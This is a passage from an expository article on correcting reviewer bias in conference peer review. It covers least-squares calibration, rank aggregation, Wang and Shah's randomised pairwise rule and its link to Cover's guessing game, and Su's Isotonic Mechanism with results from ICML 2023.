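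The proof that merging is enough follows the same steps. A single reviewer's scores are already the true qualities up to a shift and a stretch. When two groups have each recovered their papers' qualities on their own scale, a straight line converts one scale into the other. Each shared paper gives one point on that line, and two points determine it, so the merged group has one scale for all its papers.

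For the other direction, Tan and colleagues have to build a misleading case for every assignment in which merging stalls. They collapse each merged group into one reviewer, after which no two reviewers share more than one paper. Then they label the reviewers with the prime numbers 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and give the paper shared by reviewers p and q a quality of −(√p + √q). Only differences matter, so the minus sign does no harm. Now replace each of these qualities with −√(pq). For every paper that reviewer p read,

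new quality = √p × old quality + p

This is a shift and a positive stretch, so p's scores fit the new qualities as well as the old ones. But the stretch √p differs between reviewers, so the new qualities are not a common rescaling of the old ones. The order can also change. The paper shared by reviewers 3 and 5 is above the one shared by 2 and 7 under the old qualities (−3.97 against −4.06) but below it under the new ones (−3.87 against −3.74). The primes ensure that no two papers have the same quality, which the theorem requires.

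This proof shows that a stalled assignment fails for some qualities, which is much weaker than showing that it fails for most. With four reviewers and six papers, where each pair of reviewers shares one paper, merging never starts. Apart from the common shift and stretch, six numbers describe the reviewers' scales, and the six shared papers give six equations. These equations normally have one solution. The prime-number qualities are a special choice that makes one equation redundant.

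Tan and colleagues' simulations support this reading. With 1,000 papers, 1,000 reviewers and only three papers per reviewer, their method recovered the best papers perfectly from noiseless scores. If papers were assigned at random, only about nine pairs of reviewers would share two papers, so merging would stall almost at once. Yet the 3,000 scores are just enough to determine the 2,998 unknowns (1,000 qualities and 2,000 reviewer numbers, minus two for the common shift and stretch). An assignment that passes the theorem's test is therefore safe, but one that fails it may still work.

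### What the theorem means for assigning reviewers

Organisers can run the merging procedure before any scores arrive, because it depends only on which reviewers read which papers. If it stalls, Tan and colleagues suggest asking a reviewer in one group to score two papers from another. They compare this to the extra assessments that conferences already collect during the discussion after authors reply.

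The condition also sets a minimum number of reviewers. Each merge needs two shared papers, so m reviewers with k papers each can cover at most m × (k − 2) + 2 papers in one group. For 1,000 papers and five papers per reviewer, that means at least 333 reviewers. A reviewer with two papers can join a group but can't add a paper to it, and a reviewer with one paper contributes nothing to calibration. Tan and colleagues tested assignments close to this limit, with 350 reviewers. When they built the assignment so that merging would succeed, recovery was perfect without noise, and with noise it was still more accurate than with a purely random assignment.

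This would also help with clusters of specialists who share few papers with everyone else, as at NIPS 2015. In theory, two outside reviews could connect such a cluster to the rest of the conference, but the comparison between the two groups would then depend entirely on those reviews, and noise in them can make it unreliable.

In the four-proposal example, suppose B slightly overrates proposal 3, seeing a quality of 5.6 instead of 5, and gives it 3.8 instead of 3.5. The gap between proposals 2 and 3 is now 0.2 points on B's scale and still 1 on A's. The method therefore equates one of B's points with five of A's and puts proposal 1 at 13 instead of 10. If A had also read a proposal of quality 9 and given it 11, proposal 1 would wrongly rank above it. The fit has no error, because with only two shared proposals the method can match the scores exactly by treating the noise as a difference in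 scale. A third shared proposal would usually expose the mistake.

Roos and colleagues prove that the order stays the same if the noise is small enough, but they don't say how small. For realistic noise, the evidence comes from simulations.

### Simulated conferences

The simulation from the first section had 1,000 reviewers and 1,000 papers, with five papers per reviewer and room to accept 100. Tan and colleagues drew the papers' qualities from a normal distribution with mean 5.32 and standard deviation 1.2, to resemble the scores at ICLR 2019. Each reviewer got a random stretch between 0 and 2 and a random shift, typically about 2 points in either direction. In the noisy runs, reviewers typically misjudged each paper by 0.5 points. The table gives top-k precision in percent. The simulation results are averages over 20 runs, and the homework column comes from real grades.

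| Rule | Linear scales, no noise | Linear scales, noise | Mixed shapes, no noise | Mixed shapes, noise | Student homework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw mean | 40.0 | 39.2 | 39.9 | 38.6 | 80.9 |
| Quadratic programme | 97.1 | 69.2 | 76.4 | 69.8 | 80.3 |
| Bayesian model | 76.2 | 71.5 | 54.4 | 51.1 | 79.4 |
| Least squares, increasing | 91.7 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 68.8 | 78.5 |
| Least squares, linear | 100 | 80.1 | 76.4 | 67.7 | 82.2 |
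| Least squares, true shapes known | – | – | 93.2 | 71.1 | – |

With linear scales, the method has twice the precision of the raw mean, even with noise. The papers it accepts are on average 0.08 points worse than the true top 100, compared with 0.80 for the raw mean. The quadratic programme loses 28 points of precision to noise, probably in part because it limits only the average of the reviewers' scales. The Bayesian model loses less than 5 and is the least sensitive to noise, as expected of a method that corrects scores cautiously. It does poorly without noise, presumably because it leaves out the stretch.

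The simulated reviewers differ from one another far more than real ones seem to. Even without noise, their scores for a paper of average quality have a variance of about 13, which is about nine times the variance of the papers' quality (or about five times with the slightly different distribution of qualities in the appendix). For reviewers' offsets at NeurIPS 2014, Cortes and Lawrence put that ratio below a fifth. The simulation also has less noise. Its noise variance is about a sixth of the variance in quality, while at NeurIPS the variance left over after quality and offsets was as large as that of quality itself. Some of that remainder could be stretch, which their model doesn't separate out. Still, the simulation has much larger differences between reviewers for calibration to correct, and much less noise to interfere with it.

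Tan and colleagues also varied the noise. As it increased, least square calibration got steadily worse but still outperformed the other methods. The advantage of assuming that scales are linear, rather than only that they are increasing, gradually disappeared.

### Assuming the wrong shape

The theorem covers only linear scales. For the other shapes, Tan and colleagues prove that their programme finds the best-fitting functions, but not that the best fit gives the correct qualities. So they tested what happens when the assumed shape is wrong.

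In one test without noise, they replaced some of the linear reviewers with reviewers whose scores rose with quality but were otherwise random. When no linear reviewers were left, precision was only 4 points lower assuming linear scales than assuming increasing ones. The mixed columns in the table show a harder test, in which a third of the reviewers had convex scales, a third concave and a third random increasing ones. The convex reviewers could give a good paper several hundred points, while the random ones stayed between 0 and 10.

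Without noise, knowing each reviewer's true shape raised precision from 76.4% to 93.2%. With noise, it added only 2 or 3 points. The quadratic programme then did slightly better than both versions of least square calibration that lacked this knowledge, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. Conferences rarely know the shape of a reviewer's scale, and with this much noise they would gain little from finding out. Wang and Shah, discussed in the next section, avoid having to choose a shape by allowing any increasing scale.

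### Student homework

Tan and colleagues used real scores in only one test, on the Hamburg homework from an algorithms course. Each of six assignments had about 250 submissions and 200 student graders, with at least six grades per submission. Each rule had to select the half of the submissions that the teaching assistants had graded highest.

On the first assignment, least square calibration with linear scales found 82.2% of the better half of submissions, while the raw mean found 80.9%, a difference of one or two submissions out of about 125 in that half. The version that assumed only that scales are increasing did worse than the raw mean. On the other assignments, the best method varied. The linear version had a clearer lead on measures of the whole ranking, and Tan and colleagues consider it the most stable overall.

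The small gain agrees with an earlier result on the same data. Sajjadi, Alamgir and von Luxburg (2015), who collected the grades, tried a range of statistical and machine learning methods on them in *Peer Grading in a Course on Algorithms and Data Structures*. Some methods learned from the teachers' grades, and some used rankings instead of scores. None improved on the mean peer grade.

One likely reason is that these students' scales differ much less than those of the simulated reviewers. Homework in an algorithms course has right and wrong answers, which leaves less room for personal standards than judging a paper's importance does. The raw mean's errors must then come mostly from students misjudging the work or from the teaching assistants' own inconsistency, and rescaling can't fix either. Fitting two numbers per student also adds error, much as normalisation did at ICML 2012. Tan and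 colleagues warn that students may also grade strategically, which they consider rare among conference reviewers. If students do, the homework test can't show how well the method would work at a conference.

If noise is the larger problem, identifying reliable reviewers may help more than correcting anyone's scale. Least square calibration assumes that every reviewer is equally noisy. MacKay and colleagues ask assessors how uncertain each score is and give less weight to the uncertain ones, which in their simulation reduced the average error by about one more point out of 100. *Paper scoring through individual reviewer quality estimates for Open Peer Review* (2025) estimates reliability from the scores themselves, by how closely a reviewer agrees with the community's consensus. Weighting reviews this way gave significantly better estimates of quality than simple averaging, including on real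 peer review data. The best reviewers were authors whose own papers had middling scores. But this method counts a reviewer who is right when the majority is wrong as a poor one.

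## Two papers, two reviewers and no assumptions about their scales

The corrections so far all assume something about the shape of reviewers' scales. An organiser who trusts no such assumption can still conclude that a reviewer who scores one paper above another thinks the first is better. The common remedy is therefore to keep only the order of each reviewer's scores.

### Keeping only the rankings

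In the four-proposal example, reviewer A ranks proposal 2 first, then 3, then 4, and reviewer B ranks proposal 1 first, then 2, then 3. Together these rankings give the true order, 1, 2, 3, 4, so the funder correctly funds proposals 1 and 2. This would work for any increasing scales, including curved ones. But if B had not read proposal 2, the rankings would place proposals 1 and 2 above proposal 3 without showing which of the two is better.

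Reviewers also make mistakes, so real rankings contradict one another. Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, resolve the conflicts by looking for the order of all the papers that agrees with the most comparisons, where each comparison is between two scores from the same reviewer. In the example, the order 1, 2, 3, 4 agrees with all six comparisons. Finding the best order exactly takes too much computation for long lists, so they use an approximate search. The method assumes that, for every pair of papers, every reviewer is more likely to score the better one higher than lower. Reviewers can differ in any other way, but a reviewer whose taste consistently reverses a pair breaks the assumption.

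Zhang and Chen prove that the share of wrongly ordered pairs shrinks to zero given enough comparisons. If a conference has n papers and n reviewers, and assigns L papers to each reviewer roughly at random, their condition amounts to (L − 1) × q² being much larger than log n. Here q is the smallest margin by which any reviewer is more likely to order a pair correctly than wrongly. For 1,000 papers, log n is about 7, while the left side is at most 4 with five papers per reviewer. The method may still work at such a conference, but the guarantee doesn't cover it. A shortage of data limits every method to some extent. *On Top-$k$ Selection from $m$-wise Partial Rankings via Borda Counting* (2022) proves that when the best k items are barely separated from the rest, every method has a substantial chance of missing one of them.

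Rankings can also take less time to collect than scores. Arbuzov and colleagues simulate a conference where authors judge short summaries of one another's papers, either by sorting ten of them or by scoring them one at a time. They assume that sorting takes six minutes per summary and scoring takes 15, so in the time it takes to place each paper in 20 rankings, reviewers could give it only eight scores. With sorting, the conference accepts 81% of the papers that belong in the top quarter, compared with 76% with scoring. The gain comes from speed, since a single score carries slightly more information than a place among ten. The ALMA observatory, an array of radio telescopes in Chile, already asks people who apply for observing time to rank one another's proposals in sets of ten.

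Many researchers go further and believe that, without a model of reviewers' scales, the ranking is the only useful information in the scores. Wang and Shah set out to disprove this.

### When each reviewer reads one paper

The first case has two papers and two reviewers, and a fair coin decides who reads which paper. Each reviewer reads only one, so rankings contain no information. A rule that uses only rankings has to guess, and is right half the time.

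Each reviewer has a scoring function that turns quality into a score, and the only requirement is that it gives a better paper a higher score. An adversary who knows the organisers' rule may choose both functions and both qualities before the coin toss. Wang and Shah ask for a rule that is right with probability above one half whatever the adversary chooses, where the probability is over the coin toss and any random choice the rule makes.

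No deterministic rule can achieve this. For example, picking the paper with the higher score can fail. Suppose both qualities lie between 0 and 1, one reviewer reports the quality x exactly, and the other reports x + 1. The second reviewer's score is always higher, so the rule picks whichever paper that reviewer happened to read and is right half the time.

Any other deterministic rule must sometimes pick the paper with the lower score. (A rule that differs only in how it breaks ties fails on the example just given, which has no ties.) Suppose it does so when the scores are 9 and 5, perhaps on the theory that such a large gap must come from a generous reviewer. The adversary then gives both reviewers the same scale, on which the better paper scores 9 and the worse one 5. The rule picks the worse paper whichever reviewer reads it. A rule that also takes into account who gave which score might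 make this mistake under only one of the two assignments, but it would still be wrong half the time.

Picking the paper with the higher score is never worse than guessing. The better paper can't get the lower score under both assignments, because one of the reviewers would then have to score the worse paper above the better one. But for some pairs of reviewers, picking the higher score is no better than guessing.

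### Picking the higher score with some probability

Wang and Shah's rule picks the higher-scored paper most of the time, and more often when the gap between the scores is large. If the gap is d, then

probability of picking the higher-scored paper = (1 + w(d)) / 2

where w is any strictly increasing function with values from 0 up to, but not including, 1. They suggest w(d) = d / (1 + d). Equal scores then lead to a coin toss, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scored paper a 75% chance, and a gap of 4 gives it 90%.

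The proof that this always beats guessing takes a few lines. Let g be the better paper's score minus the worse paper's, which is negative when the scores point the wrong way. Let P(g) be the probability that the rule picks the better paper. P(g) rises with g, and P(g) + P(−g) = 1. Call the reviewers' scoring functions f₁ and f₂. The two assignments produce the gaps

g₁ = f₁(better) − f₂(worse)

g₂ = f₂(better) − f₁(worse)

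Adding them and regrouping by reviewer gives

g₁ + g₂ = [f₁(better) − f₁(worse)] + [f₂(better) − f₂(worse)]

Both brackets are positive, because each reviewer would score the better paper higher. So g₁ is greater than −g₂, and P(g₁) is greater than P(−g₂), which equals 1 − P(g₂). The two probabilities therefore add up to more than 1, so their average is more than one half. If the scores under one assignment favor the worse paper, the scores under the other favor the better paper by a larger gap, and the rule is more likely to pick the higher-scored paper when the gap is larger.

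Suppose the papers' qualities are 0.8 and 0.3, and one reviewer reports the true quality x while the other reports x + 1. If the accurate reviewer reads the better paper, it scores 0.8 and the worse paper scores 1.3. The worse paper leads by 0.5, so the rule picks the better one with probability 1/3. If the reviewers swap papers, the better paper scores 1.8 and the worse one 0.3. The better paper now leads by 1.5, so the rule picks it with probability 0.8. Averaged over the two assignments, the rule is right with probability 0.567, compared with 0.5 for always picking the higher score.

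The table compares the two rules for these reviewers and three other pairs. The last row is an example from *Ranking and Rating Rankings and Ratings* (Wang and Shah, 2020), a short version of the same work.

| Qualities | First reviewer | Second reviewer | Randomised rule is right | Higher score is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.3 | x | x + 1 | 56.7% | 50% |
| 0.8 and 0.3 | x | x | 66.7% | 100% |
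| 0.8 and 0.3 | x | x + 10 | 50.2% | 50% |
| 7 and 4 | gives 5 and 1 | gives 8 and 6 | 59.4% | 50% |

In the second row, both reviewers are accurate, so the higher score always identifies the better paper, but the randomised rule picks the other paper a third of the time. It loses 33.3 percentage points there and gains only 6.7 when one reviewer adds a point. If these were the only two possibilities, the randomised rule would be the better choice only if the organiser thought the generous reviewer was more than five times as likely as the accurate one.

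The function w controls this trade-off. Wang and Shah set w(d) = γd / (1 + γd), vary γ between about 0.001 and 1,000, and draw both papers' qualities at random between 0 and 1. A γ near zero amounts to guessing, and a very large γ amounts to trusting the higher score. With one reviewer who adds a point, the rule does best at γ = 1, where it makes about 9% fewer mistakes than guessing. With two accurate reviewers, it makes about 25% fewer at the same setting. Raising γ further reduces mistakes in the second case but increases them in the first, and lowering it increases them in both. But the best value depends on how much reviewers' scales differ, which the organisers don't know.

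### A random guess at the difference in strictness

The rule is closely related to a strategy that the information theorist Thomas Cover published in 1987 for a guessing game often called the two-envelope problem. One player writes two different numbers on separate slips of paper. The other picks a slip at random, reads it, and guesses whether its number is the larger one. Diamond (2018), in *A Generalized Cover's Problem*, quotes Cover's remark that "it seems absurd that he can do better" than even odds.

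Cover's strategy is to draw a random threshold from a distribution that gives every interval some probability, and to say "larger" if the number you see is above it. The answer is right half the time if the threshold lies below both numbers or above both, and always right if it falls between them. *Anna Karenina and The Two Envelopes Problem* (2020) describes the threshold as a surrogate for the number on the other slip.

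In peer review, the number on each slip is the first reviewer's score minus the second's. If the papers have qualities 0.8 and 0.3 and the second reviewer adds a point, this difference is −0.5 when the first reviewer reads the better paper and −1.5 otherwise. Those are the numbers on the two slips, and the random assignment determines which one is turned over. Whatever the scales, the difference is larger when the first reviewer has the better paper, so asking whether that reviewer has the better paper is the same as asking whether the visible number is the larger one.

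The threshold can then be read as a random guess at how much more generous the first reviewer is than the second. The rule subtracts this guess from the first reviewer's score, then picks the paper with the higher result. Any guess between −1.5 and −0.5 gives the right paper under both assignments. With w(d) = d / (1 + d), the guess falls in this range with probability 1/3 − 1/5, or 0.133. Otherwise the rule is right half the time, so its overall probability of being right is 0.133 + 0.433 = 0.567, as before.

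This also explains why choosing at random can help here. If the organisers had a correct probability model, they could always apply the correction that works best on average, and randomising would do no better on average. Without a model, any fixed correction fails for some pair of reviewers, and the guarantee has to cover that pair too.

Random assignment is essential. Diamond describes a variant of the game in which the first number is already on the table when the other player decides, at random, whether the second will be higher or lower. No strategy beats guessing there, because the player could not have been shown the second number first. *Using the Cover Guessing Game Strategy to Predict the Results* (2026) draws the same distinction. With reviewers, the rule can do worse than a coin toss. If the organisers always gave the weaker paper to the reviewer who adds a point, it would be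 right only one time in three. Conferences usually assign papers by expertise, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to them unless they choose at random among equally suitable reviewers.

### How small the advantage can be

The rule in the table is guaranteed to be right more than half the time, but not by any minimum margin. With a reviewer who adds 10 points instead of 1, it is right 50.2% of the time, and larger differences bring this even closer to 50%. *Guess the Larger Number* (Gnedin, 2016) shows that every strategy has this limit, because the player who writes the numbers can choose them at random in a way that keeps any strategy's advantage as small as desired. The writer has to choose them so that, for almost any number the opponent sees, the other is about equally likely to be larger or smaller. Writing two numbers close together isn't enough, because an opponent who knew the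 pair would always win.

A minimum margin does exist when the numbers are whole and come from a limited range. If the players use whole numbers from 1 to m + 1, Gnedin shows that the best strategy wins with probability at least 1/2 + 1/(2m), whatever the opponent does. Review scores are usually of this kind. On a scale from 1 to 10, the organisers could use w(d) = d / 9, which makes the probability of being right

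1/2 + (first reviewer's gap + second reviewer's gap) / 36

If each reviewer would score the two papers at least one point apart, the rule picks the better paper at least 55.6% of the time, however much the reviewers' scales differ. If each reviewer would score the two papers equally, the scores contain no information about which is better, and the rule is right half the time. This can easily happen on a scale with few levels.

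Wang and Shah prove that the rule for two papers still beats guessing when each score includes random error, provided the errors are independent and come from the same distribution. That distribution can be anything, and the organisers don't need to know it. But the advantage over guessing tends to shrink as the noise increases.

### Why averaging more reviewers is not enough

Suppose six reviewers are split at random between the two papers, three to each. Both papers' qualities lie between 0 and 1, and the reviewers add 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 15 points to the quality of the paper they read. The reviewer who adds 15 gives a score of at least 15, while the other paper's three scores total at most (2 + 1) + (3 + 1) + (4 + 1) = 12. The paper this reviewer read therefore always has the higher mean, but because the split is random, it is the better paper half the time.

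Taking the median doesn't help, since the six reviewers' ranges never overlap. Which of two scores is higher depends only on who gave them, so which paper has the higher median depends only on who reviewed each one. Pairing up the reviewers and counting which paper wins more pairs fails for the same reason. Wang and Shah prove that for any even number of reviewers there are scales for which the mean, the median and the count of wins are all no better than guessing.

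The example is extreme, because on a scale from 0 to 10 each of the six reviewers would have to keep all their scores within about 0.6 points of each other. It still matters because the theorem covers every increasing scale, including ones like these, and each added reviewer brings a new scale as well as a new opinion.

Wang and Shah fix this by pairing each reviewer of one paper with a reviewer of the other, applying the randomised rule to each pair, and taking a majority vote, with a coin toss for ties. Each pair's result is right more than half the time, and the random assignment makes the results independent, so the majority is also right more than half the time. If each of three pairs gives the right result with probability 0.567, the majority is right with probability 0.60.

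They tested this on three patterns of bias: one reviewer with an abnormal score, reviewers whose biases rise in steps, and both together. The randomised vote beat guessing in all three. The mean, the median and the count of wins each failed to beat guessing in at least one.

### From two papers to a ranked list

When reviewers read more than one paper, their rankings do contain information, and their scores can only add to it. Wang and Shah prove that the scores still add information under the following conditions. Each reviewer scores two papers without noise. The organisers draw the pairs of papers at random, never the same pair twice, and assign them to reviewers at random. There are at least two reviewers, but fewer than the number of possible pairs. Every order of the papers is equally likely to be the true ranking.

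Under these conditions, every order that contradicts no reviewer is equally likely to be the true one. If there are T such orders, the best rule based only on rankings picks any one of them and is right with probability 1/T. Wang and Shah improve on it like this:

1. Start from any order that contradicts no reviewer.
2. Go down the list until two neighbouring papers could swap places without contradicting anyone, and both have scores.
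3. Draw one score at random for each paper and apply the randomised rule to the two scores. Swap the papers if it picks the lower one.
4. Set aside all scores from the two reviewers involved, and continue below this pair.

The example shows this effect when B has not read proposal 2. Suppose there are only proposals 1, 2 and 3, and one reviewer reads 1 and 3 while the other reads 2 and 3. Both will put proposal 3 last, so only the order of 1 and 2 is in doubt. If B reads proposal 1 and A reads proposal 2, proposal 1 gets a 5 and proposal 2 gets an 8. The gap of 3 favours the wrong proposal, and the rule is right 12.5% of the time. If A and B swap places, the scores are 10 and 4, and the rule is right 92.9% of the time. The average is 52.7%, compared with 50% for the rankings alone.

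The proof applies the two-paper result to each pair that the method examines. If there are three such pairs, swapping or not swapping each one gives eight possible orders, all consistent with the rankings. When the true order is one of those eight, the method finds it with probability greater than 1/8, so its overall probability of finding the true order is greater than 1/T.

Beating every rankings-only rule requires assuming that the true ranking is random. Without that assumption, a rule that always favoured one order would be unbeatable whenever that order was true. For an arbitrary true ranking, Wang and Shah prove the narrower result that their method beats the rule that chooses at random among the consistent orders, which has the best worst-case performance of any rankings-only rule. They also prove that a variant that swaps at most one pair can use scores to reduce the number of wrongly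 ordered pairs and the total distance of papers from their true places.

### What this means for choosing the top k

The improvement is small when there are many papers. In simulations with randomly drawn shifts and stretches, Wang and Shah's method always reduced the number of wrongly ordered pairs, but by less as the number of papers grew. They attribute this to the method staying close to the starting order. The simulations also used many reviewers, half as many as there are pairs of papers. At that ratio, a conference with 1,000 papers would need almost 250,000 reviewers.

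The only swap that affects funding is between the last proposal above the funding line and the first one below it. Since each proposal moves by at most one place, the method can change at most one of the k selected proposals. Top-k precision therefore changes by at most 1/k, which is one percentage point when a conference accepts 100 papers.

Research on guessing games suggests that it may be hard to do much better. Diamond extends Cover's result to any number of slips, and shows that a player who sees the numbers one at a time can reconstruct their order with a better chance than by guessing at random. But Diamond notes that when the player tries to stop at the largest of three or more numbers, the actual values don't help beyond showing their order. Gnedin studies a game where the player sees one of two piles of cards and guesses which pile holds the largest number. Seeing the values helps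 if the piles are the same size, but if they aren't, the opponent can choose numbers so that the player can't do better than betting on the bigger pile. Neither game involves reviewers, but both show that an advantage in the two-number case can disappear when the problem changes slightly.

Later methods for finding the best k submissions either bring back assumptions about the scores or do not use them. Tan and colleagues allow any increasing scale but prove recovery only for linear ones. Zhang and Chen avoid modelling the scales by using only comparisons within a reviewer. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, combine thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings with comparisons between two items, and decide after each answer what to ask next. They note that a thumbs-up can mean different things to different evaluators, while a comparison is unambiguous. Their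 method uses ratings early to find out roughly which items are good, then comparisons to separate the items close to the cutoff. Its probability model assumes that a single underlying value for each item generates both kinds of answer, so the method does not protect against arbitrary scales.

Wang and Shah leave open whether a single rule could keep their worst-case guarantee and also do nearly as well as calibration when reviewers' scales are simple.

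## Asking authors to rank their own papers: the Isotonic Mechanism at ICML

The rules so far rely on what reviewers report, but a paper's authors also know something about how good it is. Authors asked to score their own work could all claim a 10, so Weijie Su, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed asking them to rank their papers instead. An author who moves one paper up the ranking has to move another down. Many researchers submit several papers to the same machine learning conference, so many could provide a ranking. Su introduced the method, the *Isotonic Mechanism*, in *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* (2021), and ICML has collected authors' rankings since 2023.

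### From a ranking to new scores

The organisers start from each paper's raw mean and look for the closest numbers that agree with the author's ranking:

minimise the sum of (adjusted score − raw mean)²

subject to the adjusted scores never rising from one paper to the next down the author's list

Suppose an author ranks papers P, Q and R in that order, and their raw means are 6, 7 and 4. Q scores higher than P, which contradicts the ranking. Raising P to 7 or lowering Q to 6 would remove the conflict with a squared change of 1. Moving both to 6.5 removes it with a total squared change of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, the smallest possible, so the adjusted scores are 6.5, 6.5 and 4.

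With more papers, the organisers go down the list and average any neighbouring scores that are in the wrong order. If the average is lower than the next paper's score, they include that paper too. Scores of 5, 6 and 7 for P, Q and R first become 5.5, 5.5 and 7, and then 6, 6 and 6.

The adjustment can bring P level with Q but never puts P ahead. It also leaves the author's total score unchanged, at 17 in the first example.

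### When an honest ranking is the author's best choice

Su (2022), in *A Truthful Owner-Assisted Scoring Mechanism*, proves that no other ranking gives an author a higher expected payoff than the true one, under these conditions:

- The author knows the true order of their papers and ranks them before seeing any scores.
- Each score is the paper's quality plus noise, and the noise in all the author's papers is independent and follows the same distribution. The noise need not average zero, so reviewers can be strict as long as they are equally likely to be strict with each paper.
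- The author's payoff is the sum of U(adjusted score) over their papers, where U is a *convex* function that never falls. Convex means that each extra point is worth at least as much as the one before it.

If an author has two papers of quality 8 and 5 and the review scores have no noise, an honest ranking leaves the scores at 8 and 5, while the reverse ranking changes both to 6.5. If the author's utility is the sum of the squared scores, the honest ranking gives 64 + 25 = 89 and the reverse ranking gives 84.5. A false ranking tends to cause more averaging, which hurts an author who gains more from one very high score than from two moderate ones. If every point were worth the same, all rankings would give the same utility, because averaging doesn't change the total.

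Su also proves that if a question gets honest answers from every author with a convex payoff, it must consist of comparisons between pairs of papers. A full ranking is the most detailed question of this kind. An author with only one paper has nothing to compare, so no useful question is certain to get an honest answer.

Su defends the convex payoff on the grounds that a talk is worth a little more than a poster, and a best paper award is worth far more than either. But many authors mainly want to get papers accepted. A higher score then matters only if it moves a paper past the acceptance threshold, so the payoff is not convex. *Eliciting Honest Information From Authors Using Sequential Review* (2023) gives the example of an author with papers of quality 2, −1 and −1 at a conference that accepts scores of 0 or more. An honest ranking gets one paper accepted. If the author ranks the best paper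 last, all three scores become 0 and all three papers are accepted.

*Isotonic Mechanism for Exponential Family Estimation in Machine Learning Peer Review* (2023), which Su co-wrote, responds with calculations for an author with two papers and an acceptance line at 6. Honest ranking is still better for the author for most pairs of qualities, but not when the gap between the papers is very large. With papers of quality 8 and 5, and noise in each score with a standard deviation of 0.7, an honest author can expect about 1.1 acceptances, and one who reverses the ranking can expect about 1.7. The false ranking shifts points from the strong paper to the weak one, and the strong paper can lose some and still be accepted. With papers of quality 6.5 and 5, the strong paper has too few points to spare, and the author can expect about 0.8 acceptances from an honest ranking and 0.6 from a false one.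 The 2023 paper adds that misranking is risky, because both papers can end up below the line. With qualities 8 and 5, that happens about one time in six, a risk some authors would probably accept.

The condition is weaker when only an author's top paper counts, as when each author may have one paper nominated for an award. *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism* (2026) proves that honesty is then optimal for any payoff that never falls as the score rises. An author gains nothing by using a false ranking to raise a second paper's score, because that paper doesn't count. With two or more nominations per author, the proof again requires convexity.

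### Why the adjusted scores are closer to the truth

If the ranking is correct, the adjusted scores are never further from the true qualities than the raw ones, measured by total squared error over the author's papers. Su's proof treats a list of scores as a point in space. The points that respect the true order form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. The true qualities lie in this set, and the adjusted scores are its closest point to the raw scores. In the triangle formed by the raw scores, the adjusted scores and the true qualities, the angle at the adjusted scores must be at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a short step from the adjusted scores towards the true qualities would reach a point in the set that is even closer to the raw scores, which is impossible. The side from the raw scores to the true qualities is opposite this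 angle, so it is the longest.

If P, Q and R have true qualities 7, 6 and 4, the raw scores of 6, 7 and 4 have a total squared error of 2, and the adjusted scores have 0.5. An individual paper's score can still become less accurate. If Q's true quality is 6.9 instead of 6, the adjustment moves its score from 7 to 6.5, while the total error falls from 1.01 to 0.41.

The gain grows with the number of papers. Su shows that if the noise is normal and the range of qualities stays fixed, the error per paper shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of papers raised to the power −2/3, so an author with eight times as many papers would have about a quarter of the error. This result describes long lists and is a poor guide to the gain for authors with two or three papers. If an author's papers differ in quality by much more than the noise, their scores are already in the right order and the ranking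 adds almost nothing.

### Only one author's papers at a time

An author's ranking compares only that author's own papers. The mechanism adjusts the author's scores without changing their total, so an author whose papers all went to harsh reviewers remains behind by the same amount.

The four proposals from the first section had true qualities of 8, 6, 5 and 4, but raw means of 5, 6, 5.25 and 6. If one researcher wrote proposals 1 and 3 and another wrote 2 and 4, honest rankings change the means to 5.125, 6, 5.125 and 6, and the funder still picks proposals 2 and 4. If one researcher wrote 1 and 4, an honest ranking moves both to 5.5. The funder then picks proposal 2 and has to break the tie between 1 and 4 some other way. A ranking corrects for the difference between a harsh and a generous reviewer only where both reviewed the same author's work.

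Differences between research areas, such as those described in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, mostly stay in the scores for the same reason. Authors who work in two areas could link them through their rankings, but if one area's reviewers are harsher, the noise doesn't follow the same distribution for each paper, and the proof that authors will rank honestly no longer holds.

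### The experiment at ICML 2023

For *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the conference's authors right after the submission deadline and told them that their answers would not affect decisions. ICML had 6,538 submissions from 18,535 authors, about 30% of whom completed the survey. Of the 4,505 with more than one submission, 1,342 ranked their papers, covering 2,592 submissions, or 39.6% of the total.

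The rankings weakly predicted the reviews. Authors' top-ranked papers averaged 4.80 on a scale from 1 to 10, and their bottom-ranked papers averaged 4.50. ICML accepted 37.8% of the top-ranked papers and 26.1% of the bottom-ranked ones. For 42.2% of the authors, the bottom-ranked paper scored at least as high as the top-ranked one, which could mean that either the authors or the reviewers misjudged the papers.

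To measure accuracy without knowing true quality, Su and colleagues picked one review of each paper at random and adjusted that score using the rankings. They then compared the raw and adjusted scores with the average of the paper's other reviews. If the reviews are independent,

measured error = true error + variance of the comparison score

The last term is the same for the raw and the adjusted scores, so the difference in measured error equals, on average, the difference in true error. True error is measured against the average score that a very large number of reviewers would give, which includes the effect of their shared tastes.

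Most papers have several authors, so Su and colleagues tried three ways of combining rankings. *Simple averaging* adjusts the scores separately for each author who gave a ranking and averages the results for each paper. The *greedy* method adjusts scores using only the longest ranking, sets that author's papers aside, and repeats with the remaining authors and papers. The *multi-owner* method groups papers that have the same set of authors into blocks and averages the authors' adjustments within each block.

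| Method | Error reduction, one review per paper | Error reduction, two reviews averaged | Honest ranking provably best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | 23.5% | 9.4% | Not in general |
| Greedy | 21.3% | 8.3% | Yes, under certain conditions |
| Multi-owner | 19.4% | 7.6% | Yes, under certain conditions |

These percentages understate the gain, because the measured error includes noise in the comparison score. With about three reviews per paper, that noise makes up roughly a third of the raw measured error of 2.57, so the true error of a single review probably fell by about 30%. The reductions in the two-review test are smaller partly because only one or two reviews remain for the comparison score, which makes it even noisier. The errors printed for that test imply reductions of 11–13%, so one of the figures is probably a misprint. Still, conferences average three or four reviews,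 which leaves less noise to remove.

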